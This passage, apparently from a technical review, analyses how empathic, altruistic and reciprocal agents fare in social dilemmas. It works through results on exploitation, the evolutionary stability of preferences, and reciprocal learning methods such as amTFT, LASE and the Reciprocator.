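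An agent that also had an envy weight of 5, the value Hughes and colleagues gave their envious agents, would stop after about 19 steps and lose only 2.4. This calculation assumes both agents know the exact slopes of their utilities. Real learners estimate them from noisy experience, so they may take longer to stop, or may stop helping a partner that would have cooperated.

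## When one side cares more than the other

In the public goods calculations above, the selfish player gave no weight to its partner's payoff. Two works from 2026 also cover cases in which both players care about each other's payoffs, but by different amounts: a simulation of empathic agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a theoretical study of players who may not know how altruistic their opponent is.

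### Empathy in active inference agents

Active inference is an approach from neuroscience for modelling behaviour. An agent has a model of what causes its observations, and it updates its beliefs as it observes more. It scores each possible action by its expected free energy, which is low if the action is likely to lead to outcomes the agent prefers or to provide useful information. The agent usually picks the action with the lowest score.

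In a study from February 2026, researchers gave such agents an empathy weight. Each agent predicts what its partner will do, then scores each action from its own point of view and from the partner's. It combines the two as

(1 − w) × own score + w × partner's score

The empathy weight (λ in the study) plays the same role as the prosocial weight in reward mixing, so we write it as w here. The agent's choices are slightly random, and it is more likely to pick the worse action when the scores are close.

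Pairs of agents played 100 rounds with these payoffs, choosing at the same time and seeing both moves after each round:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When both agents had the same weight, they both cooperated in 1 per cent of rounds at w = 0.1, 78 per cent at w = 0.3 and almost all rounds at w = 0.5. At w = 0.7, pairs quickly returned to cooperating if one agent happened to defect.

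When the agents' weights differed, the less empathic agent earned more, and the payoff gap generally grew with the difference in weights. The researchers show the gap only as a graph, but they report how often both agents cooperated when one had w = 0.5 and the other's weight varied. The payoffs below are calculated from those rates, assuming that the agent with w = 0.5 cooperated in every round.

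| Weight of the other agent | Both cooperate | Other agent's payoff per round | Payoff of the agent with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 86% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At w = 0.1, the other agent exploits its partner in the strict sense, because the partner earns less than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. At w = 0.2, it only free-rides. A small difference in empathy does little harm if both weights are high enough, since an agent with w = 0.4 cooperates almost as reliably as one with w = 0.5.

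### Foreseeing defection and cooperating anyway

The agents can also learn about their partners. A learning agent starts with many guesses about how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent and empathic its partner is. After each round, it gives more weight to the guesses that best predicted the partner's move.

Better prediction made little difference to cooperation. In the first version of the study, learning lowered mutual cooperation slightly, from 45.0 to 43.2 per cent at w = 0.2. A revised version reports a modest increase, mainly for agents whose empathy was close to the level needed for cooperation. Agents that could predict their partners but had w = 0 almost never cooperated with each other.

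The revised version includes a more direct test of exploitation. An agent with w = 0.6 that could learn about its partner played 100 rounds against each of several fixed strategies, and it cooperated in at least 97 per cent of rounds with all of them. Against a partner that always defected, it earned an average of 0.00 per round and the partner earned 5.00, even though its predictions were almost perfect. Their Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.001. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting 50 per cent gives 0.25.

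The agent's utility explains this behaviour. At w = 0.6, cooperating with a defector is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, while defecting is worth 1. With a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2. The agent therefore has a stronger reason to cooperate when it knows its partner will defect, because by cooperating it gives up only 1 point and its partner gains 4. With a cooperator, it gives up 2 points and its partner gains 3.

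An exploited agent may not know that it is being exploited, or it may know and still cooperate. The guilty agent in the previous section, which kept contributing for 400 steps after meeting a selfish partner, had the first problem. It would have stopped at once if it had been able to predict its partner's behavior and adjust immediately. The empathic agent has the second problem. Better prediction would not help it, because the weight it gives its partner is fixed and it cannot withdraw its concern when the partner doesn't return it. The paper suggests making the weight depend on how empathic the partner appears to be, but does not test this.

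Comparing an agent's predictions with its actions can show which problem it has. If it predicts cooperation and the partner defects, it is mistaken about the partner. If it predicts defection and cooperates anyway, it is acting on its preferences.

Planning further ahead doesn't solve the second problem either. The first version of the study reported that looking three rounds ahead instead of one cut mutual cooperation from 78 to 60 per cent at w = 0.3. In the revised version, planning reduced cooperation only slightly between equally empathic agents and greatly increased it with tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats the other player's last move. Planning helps with tit-for-tat because cooperating now leads the partner to cooperate later. A partner that always defects never responds, so an agent that looks ahead still has no reason to stop cooperating.

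The exploitation result should carry over to reinforcement learners with a fixed prosocial weight. Suppose such an agent plays this game without memory, and its partner cooperates with probability q. Cooperating changes the agent's utility by

5w − 1 − q

If w is above 0.4, this is positive for every q, so a policy-gradient learner learns to cooperate even with a permanent defector. The researchers also expect the separation between prediction and concern to appear in other kinds of agents that model their partners. It would be harder to detect in most of the agents described earlier, which make no explicit predictions about their partners. The exact cooperation rates are less likely to carry over, because they depend on how randomly the agents choose and come from a game with only two moves.

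### How much altruism cooperation requires

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players play once. Each player's utility is

own payoff + a × opponent's payoff

The altruism level a (α in the paper) is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for one that counts both payoffs equally. A player with altruism level a makes the same choices as one with a prosocial weight of a/(1 + a).

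How much altruism a player needs depends on how likely it thinks the opponent is to cooperate. If that probability is q, the player cooperates when

a ≥ [(P − S) + qK] / [(T − P) − qK]

T, R, P and S are the same payoffs as in the first section, and K is greed (T − R) minus fear (P − S). The table compares the simulation's game, where greed is larger and K is positive, with one of Hashidate's examples, where fear is larger and K is negative. Prosocial weights are in parentheses.

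| Opponent expected to | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1/4 (0.20) | 1 (0.50) |
| Cooperate half the time | 3/7 (0.30) | 3/5 (0.375) |
| Cooperate | 2/3 (0.40) | 1/3 (0.25) |

The middle row is Hashidate's benchmark threshold, which in general is

(T − R + P − S) / (T + R − P − S)

In the first game, a player who expects the opponent to cooperate needs more altruism to cooperate too, because defecting becomes more tempting. In the second game, the same expectation means the player needs less altruism, because they have less to fear.

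### When the opponent is more altruistic

Hashidate also finds that, in a mixed equilibrium, a more altruistic opponent can make cooperation either more or less attractive. In such an equilibrium, both players randomise and neither can gain by changing its probabilities, so each must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Each player's probability of cooperating must therefore be one that makes the other indifferent, and that probability depends on how altruistic the other is.

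In the first game, that probability is (4a − 1)/(1 + a), where a is now the opponent's altruism. It rises from 0 at a = 1/4 to 1 at a = 2/3, and is one half at a = 3/7. In the second game, it falls from 1 at a = 1/3 to 0 at a = 1. The sign of K determines whether the probability rises or falls as a increases.

Hashidate goes further and concludes that when players know each other's altruism, cooperation requires the opponent's altruism to reach a threshold. This doesn't hold in general. Suppose that in the first game a player with a = 0.5 meets a selfish player, which defects whatever the altruist does. Cooperating gives the altruist a utility of 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and defecting gives it 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the altruist cooperates and the selfish player exploits it. The altruist's own altruism determines its choice, as the cutoff rule above implies. Hashidate's proposition wrongly implies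 that the altruist would defect.

Reinforcement learners are also unlikely to settle in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose two policy-gradient learners both have a = 0.5 in the first game. Each becomes more cooperative if the other cooperates less than two-thirds of the time, and less cooperative if the other cooperates more than that. Any difference between them therefore grows until one always cooperates and the other always defects. One agent can end up exploiting another that is equally altruistic. In the second game, the same learners would end up either both cooperating or both defecting.

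### When altruism is private

Hashidate then assumes that each player knows its own altruism but not its opponent's. Each player needs to estimate only q, the probability that its opponent will cooperate. In equilibrium, if the players' beliefs are correct, q must equal the share of opponents altruistic enough to cooperate.

When greed is larger than fear, there is only one symmetric equilibrium. For example, if altruism levels in the first game are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, the players who cooperate are those with an altruism level a above about 0.44, or 54 per cent of the population. About half of all randomly formed pairs then consist of one cooperator and one defector. Everyone in this population cares about others to some extent and has correct beliefs about the population, but the more altruistic player in each mixed pair is exploited.

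When fear is larger, the same population can have more than one equilibrium. In the second game, with altruism spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, everyone defects if they expect others to defect and cooperates if they expect others to cooperate. Hashidate concludes that groups with identical preferences can behave differently because their members hold different beliefs about each other.

However, the all-defect equilibrium in this example is fragile. If players expect even 10 per cent of opponents to cooperate, about 14 per cent will cooperate. If they then revise their expectations to match, cooperation keeps growing until everyone cooperates. Reinforcement learners that sometimes try cooperating would probably leave the all-defect equilibrium in the same way, if they meet opponents from the whole population.

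Hashidate also reports several equilibria for players with envy and guilt, including one in which about 86 per cent cooperate. But that example spreads guilt weights evenly from 0 to 3, although the paper's definition requires them to be below 1. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is that nobody cooperates.

### Doubting one's own beliefs

A player may also distrust its estimate of how altruistic others are. Hashidate models this with a confidence parameter, θ. The lower θ is, the more the player shifts its belief towards less altruistic opponents as a precaution.

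In Hashidate's example, T = 10, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, which again gives a benchmark of 3/7. The player initially believes that 64 per cent of opponents are above the benchmark. The share falls to 57 per cent with θ = 20 and to 36 per cent with θ = 5. Hashidate treats cooperation as viable only if the share is at least 50 per cent, which requires a θ of at least about 10.3, and concludes that doubt alone can destroy cooperation.

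This conclusion conflicts with the cutoff rule. Greed is larger than fear in this example, so a player that expects less cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate. A player with a = 0.5 cooperates if it thinks the opponent's probability of cooperating is at most 0.58. The viability test depends only on how altruistic the opponent seems, and Hashidate acknowledges that it is an approximation that ignores how the opponent responds in equilibrium.

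Doubt about the opponent can end cooperation when fear is larger than greed. In the second game, a player with a = 0.5 cooperates only if it thinks the opponent will cooperate at least two-thirds of the time. If doubt lowers its estimate from 80 to 60 per cent, it defects.

### From beliefs to learned behaviour

Hashidate's players calculate their best choice from known payoffs and never learn. The cutoff rule still applies to simple reinforcement learners that mix rewards in the same way, if q is the partner's actual rate of cooperation instead of a belief about it. A learner doesn't have to know why its partner cooperates, because its updates depend only on the rewards it receives. The results about doubt are harder to apply to learners, since the ones described earlier have no separate belief about a partner's altruism.

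Estimating altruism from behaviour could give a learner such a belief. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a way to do this from recordings of a group playing a game over many time steps. It assumes each agent acts almost optimally for a mixture of its own reward and the others' rewards. Altruism levels of 0 and 1 mean the same as in Hashidate's model, and negative levels mean an agent wants to harm the others.

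The method also assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. A conditional cooperator doesn't fit this model, because it may help one partner and refuse another. If the recordings show it only with cooperative partners, it could look like an agent that helps everybody, even those that exploit it.

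## Whether altruistic preferences survive selection

In nearly all the unequal encounters described so far, the agent that cares more earns less than its partner. But a selfish agent in the same position might have earned even less, so caring isn't necessarily a disadvantage. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a prosocial agent often earned more for itself because its partner learned to hunt too. Economists have studied when such benefits are large enough for altruism to spread among selfish players, and when selfish newcomers would drive it out.

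### Choosing by preference, spreading by payoff

The indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992, applies selection to preferences, whereas standard evolutionary game theory applies it to actions. Each player chooses what is best by its own preferences, which may include concern for others. The resulting material payoffs, such as food or money, determine how quickly each kind of preference spreads through inheritance or imitation. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone has it, a different preference held by a few newcomers cannot spread.

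Altruistic preferences may survive selection even though an altruist sometimes gives up material payoff. If others know its preferences, they can predict what it will do and adjust their own behaviour, which may benefit the altruist.

### Effort that encourages effort

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is Altruism Evolutionarily Stable?*, gave the best-known example. Two players choose efforts x and y, and the first earns

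x(ky + m − x)

The second player's payoff has the same form with x and y swapped. The constant m is positive, and k, between −1 and 1, measures how one player's effort affects the other. If k is positive, a partner's effort raises the player's payoff and makes the player's own effort more productive.

Each player maximises its own payoff plus a times its partner's, where the altruism level a runs from 0 to 1. The first player's best effort is then

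x = [m + (1 + a)ky] / 2

With k = 0.5 and m = 6, two selfish players each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Two players with a = 1 each choose 6 and earn 18, which gives them the highest combined payoff. The table shows what the row player earns when some players are selfish and others have a = 1/3.

| Effort game | Selfish partner | Partner with a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 16.00 | 16.74 |
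| Player with a = 1/3 | 16.07 | 16.88 |

An altruist earns more than a selfish player would with the same partner, whether that partner is selfish (16.07 against 16) or altruistic (16.88 against 16.74). A few altruists can therefore spread in a selfish population, where most players have selfish partners, and a selfish newcomer cannot spread in an altruistic population. This holds even though the altruist in a mixed pair earns less than its selfish partner (16.07 against 16.74).

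The advantage comes from the partner's response. A selfish player's payoff is flat at its best effort, so working slightly harder costs it almost nothing. A selfish partner that expects the extra effort raises its own by a quarter as much, which brings a larger gain. As a rises, so does the cost of further effort. In a population where everyone has the same a, one more unit of effort costs the player aky, and the partner responds with (1 + a)k/2 more units, each worth kx. Since x and y are equal, cost and gain balance when

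a = k / (2 − k)

This is the stable level, 1/3 in the example. Greater altruism can lower a player's payoff. A player with a = 1 and a selfish partner earns 15.43, less than the 16 it would get if both were selfish. The partner earns 18.37, more than the 18 it would get if both had a = 1, so it is exploiting the altruist in the strict sense.

Altruism is stable here because more effort by one player leads the other to make more too, a property economists call strategic complementarity. *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, 鵜野's review of preference-based evolutionary games, works through Bester and Güth's extension to other payoff functions. Altruism can be stable only if the players' efforts are complements. If more effort by one player instead leads the other to make less, the other player's response to altruism hurts the altruist.

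Many social dilemmas don't meet that condition. In the linear public goods game described earlier, a selfish player contributes nothing whatever its partner does, so altruism lowers the altruist's payoff without changing the selfish player's behavior. Altruism may fare even worse in Cleanup, because once some agents keep the river clean, the others have less reason to help.

### Known preferences can also favour spite

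When k is negative, each player's effort harms the other. This happens when two firms that sell similar products choose how much to produce, because each firm's output lowers the price the other can charge. Bester and Güth found that selfishness was stable in such games, but they had ruled out negative values of a, which would make a player willing to lower its own payoff to harm its partner.

Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, and Possajennikov (2000) extended the analysis to spite. The formula for the stable level stays the same, so a negative k gives a negative a. For k = −0.5 and m = 10, the stable level is −0.2. Two selfish firms again earn 16 each. A spiteful firm facing a selfish one earns 16.07, because the selfish firm expects it to produce a lot and cuts its own output. The selfish firm earns 15.58. Once spite has spread, each firm earns 15.63, so none would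 gain by returning to selfishness.

Selection therefore favours whichever preference draws a useful reaction from the partner, even if it leaves the population poorer. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game, a player benefits from some departure from maximising its own material payoff when others know about it.

A population can also split into groups that give different weights to others' payoffs. Cheikbossian and Peña find this in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, where players imitate those who earn more and individual efforts complement each other to varying degrees.

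### When nobody can see preferences

These results require players to know each other's preferences. Suppose that in the first example, with k = 0.5, a selfish player cannot tell that its partner is an altruist. It expects another selfish player and chooses an effort of 4. The altruist with a = 1/3 works harder but gets no extra effort in return, so it earns 15.89 instead of 16.07. This is less than the 16 that selfish players earn with each other, so altruism no longer spreads.

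An altruistic population is vulnerable too, if a selfish newcomer can pass for an altruist. The newcomer's partners choose an effort of 4.5, as they would with another altruist. The newcomer chooses 4.13 and earns 17.02, more than the altruists' 16.88. If its partners had recognised it as selfish, they would have worked less and it would have earned only 16.74.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied this problem for games with a finite number of actions. According to the summary in *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012), they found that when players meet at random and keep their preferences private, stable populations behave as if everyone maximised their own material payoff. Other preferences can survive only if they lead to the same behaviour.

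Some altruism can earn more than selfishness even when preferences are only partly visible. In the example, if a selfish partner recognises the altruist in one match out of ten, and the altruist knows when this has happened, an altruism level of up to about 0.05 would still earn slightly more than selfishness. Bester and Güth, following the economist Robert Frank, argue that people reveal their feelings through their faces and voices. But the more these signals influence others, the more a selfish player gains by faking them.

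Partial altruism may not survive even when preferences are perfectly visible. Dekel and colleagues also show that if players can see each other's preferences and any preference can arise, a stable population must reach an efficient outcome. Otherwise, newcomers could behave like residents when they meet residents but cooperate more fully with each other, a strategy known as the secret handshake. The altruists with a = 1/3 are vulnerable to this, because newcomers who chose an effort of 6 with each other would earn 18.

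### When like meets like

Alger and Weibull keep preferences private but drop the assumption that players meet at random. People often deal with relatives, neighbours or others who share their values, so a player may meet someone with the same preferences more often than by chance. The index of assortativity, σ, measures this tendency as the probability that a member of a rare type in a large population is matched with its own type. It is 0 under random matching and 1 if each type meets only itself.

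Write π(x, y) for the material payoff of playing x against y. A player whom Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* maximises

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first term is the player's actual payoff. The second, weighted by the degree of morality κ, is the payoff the player would get if its partner acted the same way. This term resembles Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

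Alger and Weibull prove, under some technical conditions, that a population with κ = σ is stable against any newcomers who would behave differently. A rare newcomer that plays x among residents who play y meets its own kind with probability σ, so on average it earns

(1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x)

A resident with κ = σ maximises exactly this. Residents therefore already choose the action that would earn a newcomer the most, and a newcomer that acts differently earns less.

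In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, each member of a population of cooperators earns 3. A rare defector earns 4 when it meets a cooperator and 1 when it meets another defector, for an average of 4 − 3σ. Defectors cannot spread if σ is above 1/3, and a moral player cooperates only if κ is also above 1/3. The population of cooperators is then stable, even though a defector still exploits any cooperator it meets. With random matching, σ is 0 and selfishness is stable, which agrees with Dekel and colleagues.

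A moral player and an altruist can behave alike for different reasons. An altruist considers how its action affects the partner's actual payoff. A moral player's utility contains only its own payoff function, but it considers what would happen if both players acted the same way. The two behave differently in a two-player weak-link game where each player earns twice the lower effort minus its own effort. When both players make the same low effort, an altruist has no reason to raise its effort alone, as in the five-player version described earlier. A moral player with κ above 1/2 would raise its effort, because both would gain if both did so.

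Some evidence suggests that people help others in ways that inequity aversion cannot explain. Alger and Weibull cite an experiment by Charness and Rabin in which about half the participants chose 375 for themselves and 750 for another person over 400 each. Someone who dislikes earning less than others would choose the equal split. If well-being grows with the logarithm of wealth, a degree of morality just above 0.1 would explain the choice, but so would a similar degree of altruism.

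### The cost of a complicated strategy

Players in the indirect approach always choose the best reply to what they expect of their partner, so a partner with the right preferences can influence what they do. In the example with two firms, the selfish firm cut its output because it knew the other was spiteful. If it had kept its output at 4, the spiteful firm would have earned only 15.96 and gained nothing from its spite.

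DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, add such fixed strategies to the model. Their players either commit to one action or choose a best reply according to a known level of altruism or spite. When both strategies are available, either selfish or other-regarding behaviour can persist. No newcomer can earn more than the members of a stable population of either type, but some can earn the same, and the population cannot drive those out.

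A small penalty for complicated strategies changes the result. Calculating a best reply is more complicated than repeating one action, so if players face only one game and calculation carries any penalty, the only stable strategy is to repeat the action that two selfish players would settle on. The penalty also blocks the secret handshake, because recognising one's own kind and treating it differently takes an even more complicated strategy.

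Fixed actions can become a disadvantage when players face several games, because a player must learn a separate action for each game or accept a poor fit, whereas a player guided by preferences can use the same level of altruism in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated this trade-off with populations of ten players who faced two versions of Bester and Güth's game over 30 rounds of selection. In the main tests, each distinct action or altruism level carried a penalty of 0.001 or 0.002, and the ability to calculate best replies carried a penalty of 0.00001.

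When k was close to zero in one game, altruism usually evolved if k was strongly positive in the other, and spite if it was strongly negative. If k was between −0.1 and 0.1, the population ended up with almost no concern for others. An equal mix of games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5 led to some altruism. When one game had k = −0.75 and the other 0.05, the population became spiteful even if the first game made up only about a tenth of its encounters. A few games with strong effects can therefore shape how players behave in all the others.

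DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost per action in these simulations close to the lowest value that almost always made preferences win, so the results show that complexity costs can support altruism or spite, but not how often they do. The researchers acknowledge that the cost of an extra action may look unrealistically large beside the cost of calculation. However, it is small compared with the payoffs. Two selfish players earn about 0.44 each in their game with k = 0.5, and a cost of 0.002 is less than half a per cent of that.

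Evolved concern didn't always make the population better off. When games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5 were mixed, a high enough cost per action led to the highest total payoff in the simulations if up to 70 per cent of the games had k = −0.5. At 90 per cent, the total was close to the lowest.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learners trained together on many tasks might develop other-regarding preferences for similar reasons, since training often penalises complex policies and neural networks tend to learn simple functions. They did not test this with learning agents.

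### Evolving rewards in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang, Hughes and colleagues had already combined selection with reinforcement learning in 2018. They trained populations of 50 agents in Cleanup and Harvest, drawing five for each episode. Each agent learned from its own reward plus an internal reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from every player's recent rewards. This network stayed fixed within an episode while the agent's policy learned. Over many episodes, the program replaced less successful agents or networks with slightly altered copies of more successful ones.

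Each copy inherited its predecessor's motivations, learned policy, and settings such as the learning rate. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian. The researchers varied who played with whom, whether each agent had its own reward network, and whose earnings determined which networks survived.

| Matching | Reward network | Networks selected by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
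| Random | None | – | Poor in both games |
| Random | One per agent | The agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| By cooperativeness | None | – | Poor in both games |
| By cooperativeness | One per agent | The agent's own return | High in both games |
| Random | One shared by all five players | The group's total return | High in both games |

The setup in the second row is close to the one Dekel and colleagues describe. Agents met at random, could not see each other's reward networks and reproduced according to their own earnings. Their reward networks tended to become selfish.

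Matching agents by cooperativeness solved this problem only when combined with reward networks. The program ranked agents and placed those with similar ranks together. In Cleanup, the rank depended on how much an agent had cleaned in its last episode. In Harvest, an agent counted as cooperative if it had earned less than the group average, which could also be true of an agent that was bad at finding apples. Agents could not fake a high rank without cleaning or giving up apples. Wang, Hughes and colleagues note that multi-agent environments rarely offer signals that are this hard to fake.

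Sharing a reward network made this ranking unnecessary. The program picked one network from a separate population and gave it to all five players for the episode. It still selected policies by each agent's own return, but reward networks by what the whole group earned. These groups did about as well as agents with hand-designed inequity aversion. In Harvest, they also fined each other less than agents with individual networks did.

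In Alger and Weibull's terms, the shared reward networks had an assortativity of 1, because each one played only with copies of itself. A network that made its agents selfish could therefore never exploit a more generous one. Its group would just earn less, so it would leave fewer copies. This arrangement suits a designer who controls the motivations of every agent, but it cannot protect a generous agent that meets a selfish one from elsewhere.

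## Agents that stop helping an exploiter

A designer who controls only one agent cannot make sure that it meets others like itself, so a generous agent needs a way to protect itself. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) argue that agents trained with inequity aversion, empathic Q-learning or altruistic gradient adjustment may do less harm but cannot change how selfish agents behave. This criticism is too strong for the envious agents of Hughes and colleagues, which fine greedy neighbours, but it fits most of the other agents.

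An agent can instead make its help depend on how the other agent behaves. It can withdraw cooperation for a while, stop giving gifts, or return whatever good or harm it receives.

### Tit-for-tat with learned policies

In a game like Coins, cooperation consists of a long series of steps, so tit-for-tat has no single move to copy. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) adapts the strategy to such games as approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

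They built the strategy from separate parts because ordinary training rarely finds it. In one of their tests, policy-gradient learners played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could base each move on both players' previous moves, which is enough to learn tit-for-tat. The learners reliably cooperated only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move whatever the partner did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

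An amTFT agent first learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. For the selfish policy, each copy learns from its own reward. For the cooperative policy, both learn from the sum of their rewards. The agent then meets an unknown partner and plays as follows:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. It compares each of the partner's moves with the move the cooperative policy would have made. If they differ, it simulates the game many times from each move, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average return is what the partner gained by deviating.
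3. It adds this gain to a running total.
4. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than the total gain multiplied by a constant α, which is greater than 1.
5. It resets the total and cooperates again, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

The condition for k in the paper's main text has two terms in the wrong order, but the proof in the appendix has them in the correct order.

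In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, a partner that defects on a cooperator gains 1, and each round of mutual defection gives it 2 less than mutual cooperation would. If α is just above 1, one round of punishment is enough.

### What the guarantee covers

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that cooperating is the partner's best reply to amTFT if, in every situation, the partner would lose more than d*/δ from permanent mutual defection. Here d* is the largest gain from any single deviation and δ is the discount factor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the condition is 2/(1 − δ) > 1/δ, so δ must be above one-third.

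The proof also assumes that:

- the agent knows the exact value of every move, and nothing happens by accident;
- any two cooperative policies work together and divide the total in the same way;
- during a punishment, the partner can do no better than follow its own selfish policy.

If there are several ways to cooperate, two well-meaning agents may choose different ones. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave that problem open.

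The theorem shows that a partner doesn't benefit from defecting, but some partners will defect anyway. If the partner always defects and the agent punishes each defection for one round, the agent alternates between earning 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, while the partner averages 2.5. This is not exploitation in the strict sense, because the partner would have earned 3 by cooperating. But the agent would have earned 1 by defecting throughout. With nine rounds of punishment per defection, the agent averages 0.9 and the partner 1.3. In an endless game, the defector can take advantage of the agent each time it returns to cooperating, so Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment.

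### Coins and Pong

The main test used Coins, where the pair does best if each player takes only its own colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran 1,000 games for each pairing. They included Grim, which switches permanently to the selfish policy the first time its partner makes a move the cooperative policy would not have made. The table shows the average return of the agent in each row.

| Coins | With a cooperator | With a defector | With amTFT |
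|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 33 |

The defector exploits the unconditional cooperator, but earns 32 points against amTFT, less than half of what it would get by cooperating. The amTFT agent still earns 16 points less than it would by defecting from the start.

Two Grim agents earned only 2 each. There are often several equally good routes to a coin, and Grim treats any route it wouldn't have taken itself as a betrayal. An amTFT agent ignores such differences because they don't increase the partner's return.

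The second game was a version of Pong in which scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from the other player, so the players do best by keeping the ball in play. The evidence here is weaker because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. In the summary table, a partner of amTFT earns 2.5 points more by cooperating than by defecting, but in the full results it earns −4 either way.

In another Coins test, a selfish learner trained with a partner that had a fixed strategy. The learner took every coin when the partner always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate when the partner used amTFT, and both agents earned more. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same test in Pong but could not get the learning algorithm to train stably.

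To protect itself this way, the agent needs both players' rewards during training and a simulator of the game while it plays. Lerer and Peysakhovich also replaced the simulations with a learned value function, but small errors added up over the game. The learned function needed an extra stage of training and still maintained cooperation less well than the simulations did.

### Gifts that depend on the partner

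Wang, Beliaev and colleagues studied gifts of a fixed size, which a selfish agent could keep without giving anything back. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LASE, an agent that shares its reward with other agents according to how much each has just helped it.

To work out the share, LASE compares what the other agent did with what it might have done instead:

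1. A value network estimates LASE's return, Q, given what everyone has just done.
2. The program replaces agent j's action with each alternative in turn, keeps all the other actions the same, and estimates Q again.
3. A second network predicts how likely j was to take each action. Since LASE cannot see what j sees, a third network first converts LASE's view into an estimate of j's.
4. The average of the alternative values, weighted by these probabilities, is the counterfactual baseline, the return LASE would expect from j's usual behaviour.

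With N agents, the share of LASE's reward that goes to j is

(actual Q − baseline) / [(N − 1) × (highest Q − lowest Q)]

where the highest and lowest values are those that j's possible actions would produce. If the result is negative, j gets nothing. LASE keeps whatever it doesn't give away and trains its policy on its reward after all gifts, given and received.

Suppose LASE has one partner, which can either clean, making LASE's expected return 10, or eat, making it 2. If LASE assigns each action equal probability, the baseline is 6. A partner that cleans receives a (10 − 6)/8 share, or half, of LASE's reward at that step, and one that eats receives nothing.

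### Predictable helpers and unpredictable ones

Oddly, the more LASE expects a partner to clean, the less it gives the partner for cleaning. If LASE predicts cleaning with probability p, a partner that cleans gets a share 1 − p of LASE's reward. That share is 10 per cent when p is 90 per cent, and a perfectly predictable cleaner gets nothing. If the predictions are accurate, the share averaged over all steps is p(1 − p). A partner that cleans half the time therefore averages 25 per cent, while partners that clean 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time both average 9 per cent.

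This may be why LASE agents do not fully cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As each agent becomes more predictable, gifts shrink and defecting again earns more reward than cooperating. With the payoffs Kong and colleagues used, the learning equation in their appendix settles at a cooperation rate of 0.83, though their trained agents reached about 0.93.

Kong and colleagues placed LASE in Cleanup with an agent that always cleaned, one that only tried to collect apples and one that acted at random. LASE gave the most to the cleaner, less to the random agent and least to the apple collector. The gift sizes appear only in a graph. The large gifts to the cleaner seem to conflict with the formula, but the network that predicts other agents' actions learns partly from what earns LASE reward, so an agent that always cleans may keep exceeding its predictions.

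In a second Cleanup test, LASE trained with three selfish learners. A group of four selfish learners earned almost nothing. With LASE in the group, one of the selfish learners learned to clean in return for gifts, while the other two and LASE ate apples. When Kong and colleagues replaced LASE with an agent that learned from the group's total reward, the group earned about the same total, but that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

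LASE avoided that outcome, but the two selfish eaters still free-rode on the cleaning, since only LASE gave up reward for it. LASE can withhold gifts from an exploiter but cannot stop it from eating the apples that cleaning produces.

LASE's actions are also partly protected from exploitation, because it learns from its own reward after gifts are counted. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a permanent defector that gives nothing, cooperating brings LASE no benefit, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation then collapses, but neither agent exploits the other.

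Because of this caution, groups made up entirely of LASE agents earned a lower collective return in Cleanup, Coins and a snow-clearing game than groups whose agents learned from the group's total reward. However, the LASE agents' rewards in Cleanup were more equal, with an equality score of 0.80 compared with 0.50.

### Rewarding an agent for repayment

The Reciprocator, an agent from Zhou and colleagues, can return harm as well as help. It learns from its own reward plus an internal reward for treating its partner as the partner has treated it.

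The Reciprocator also compares actual actions with expected ones. The partner's influence at each step is the difference between the Reciprocator's expected return after the partner's actual move and its expected return from the partner's usual behaviour. The Reciprocator's influence on the partner is defined in the same way. It keeps a running balance:

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner

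The internal reward at each step is

old balance × its influence on the partner

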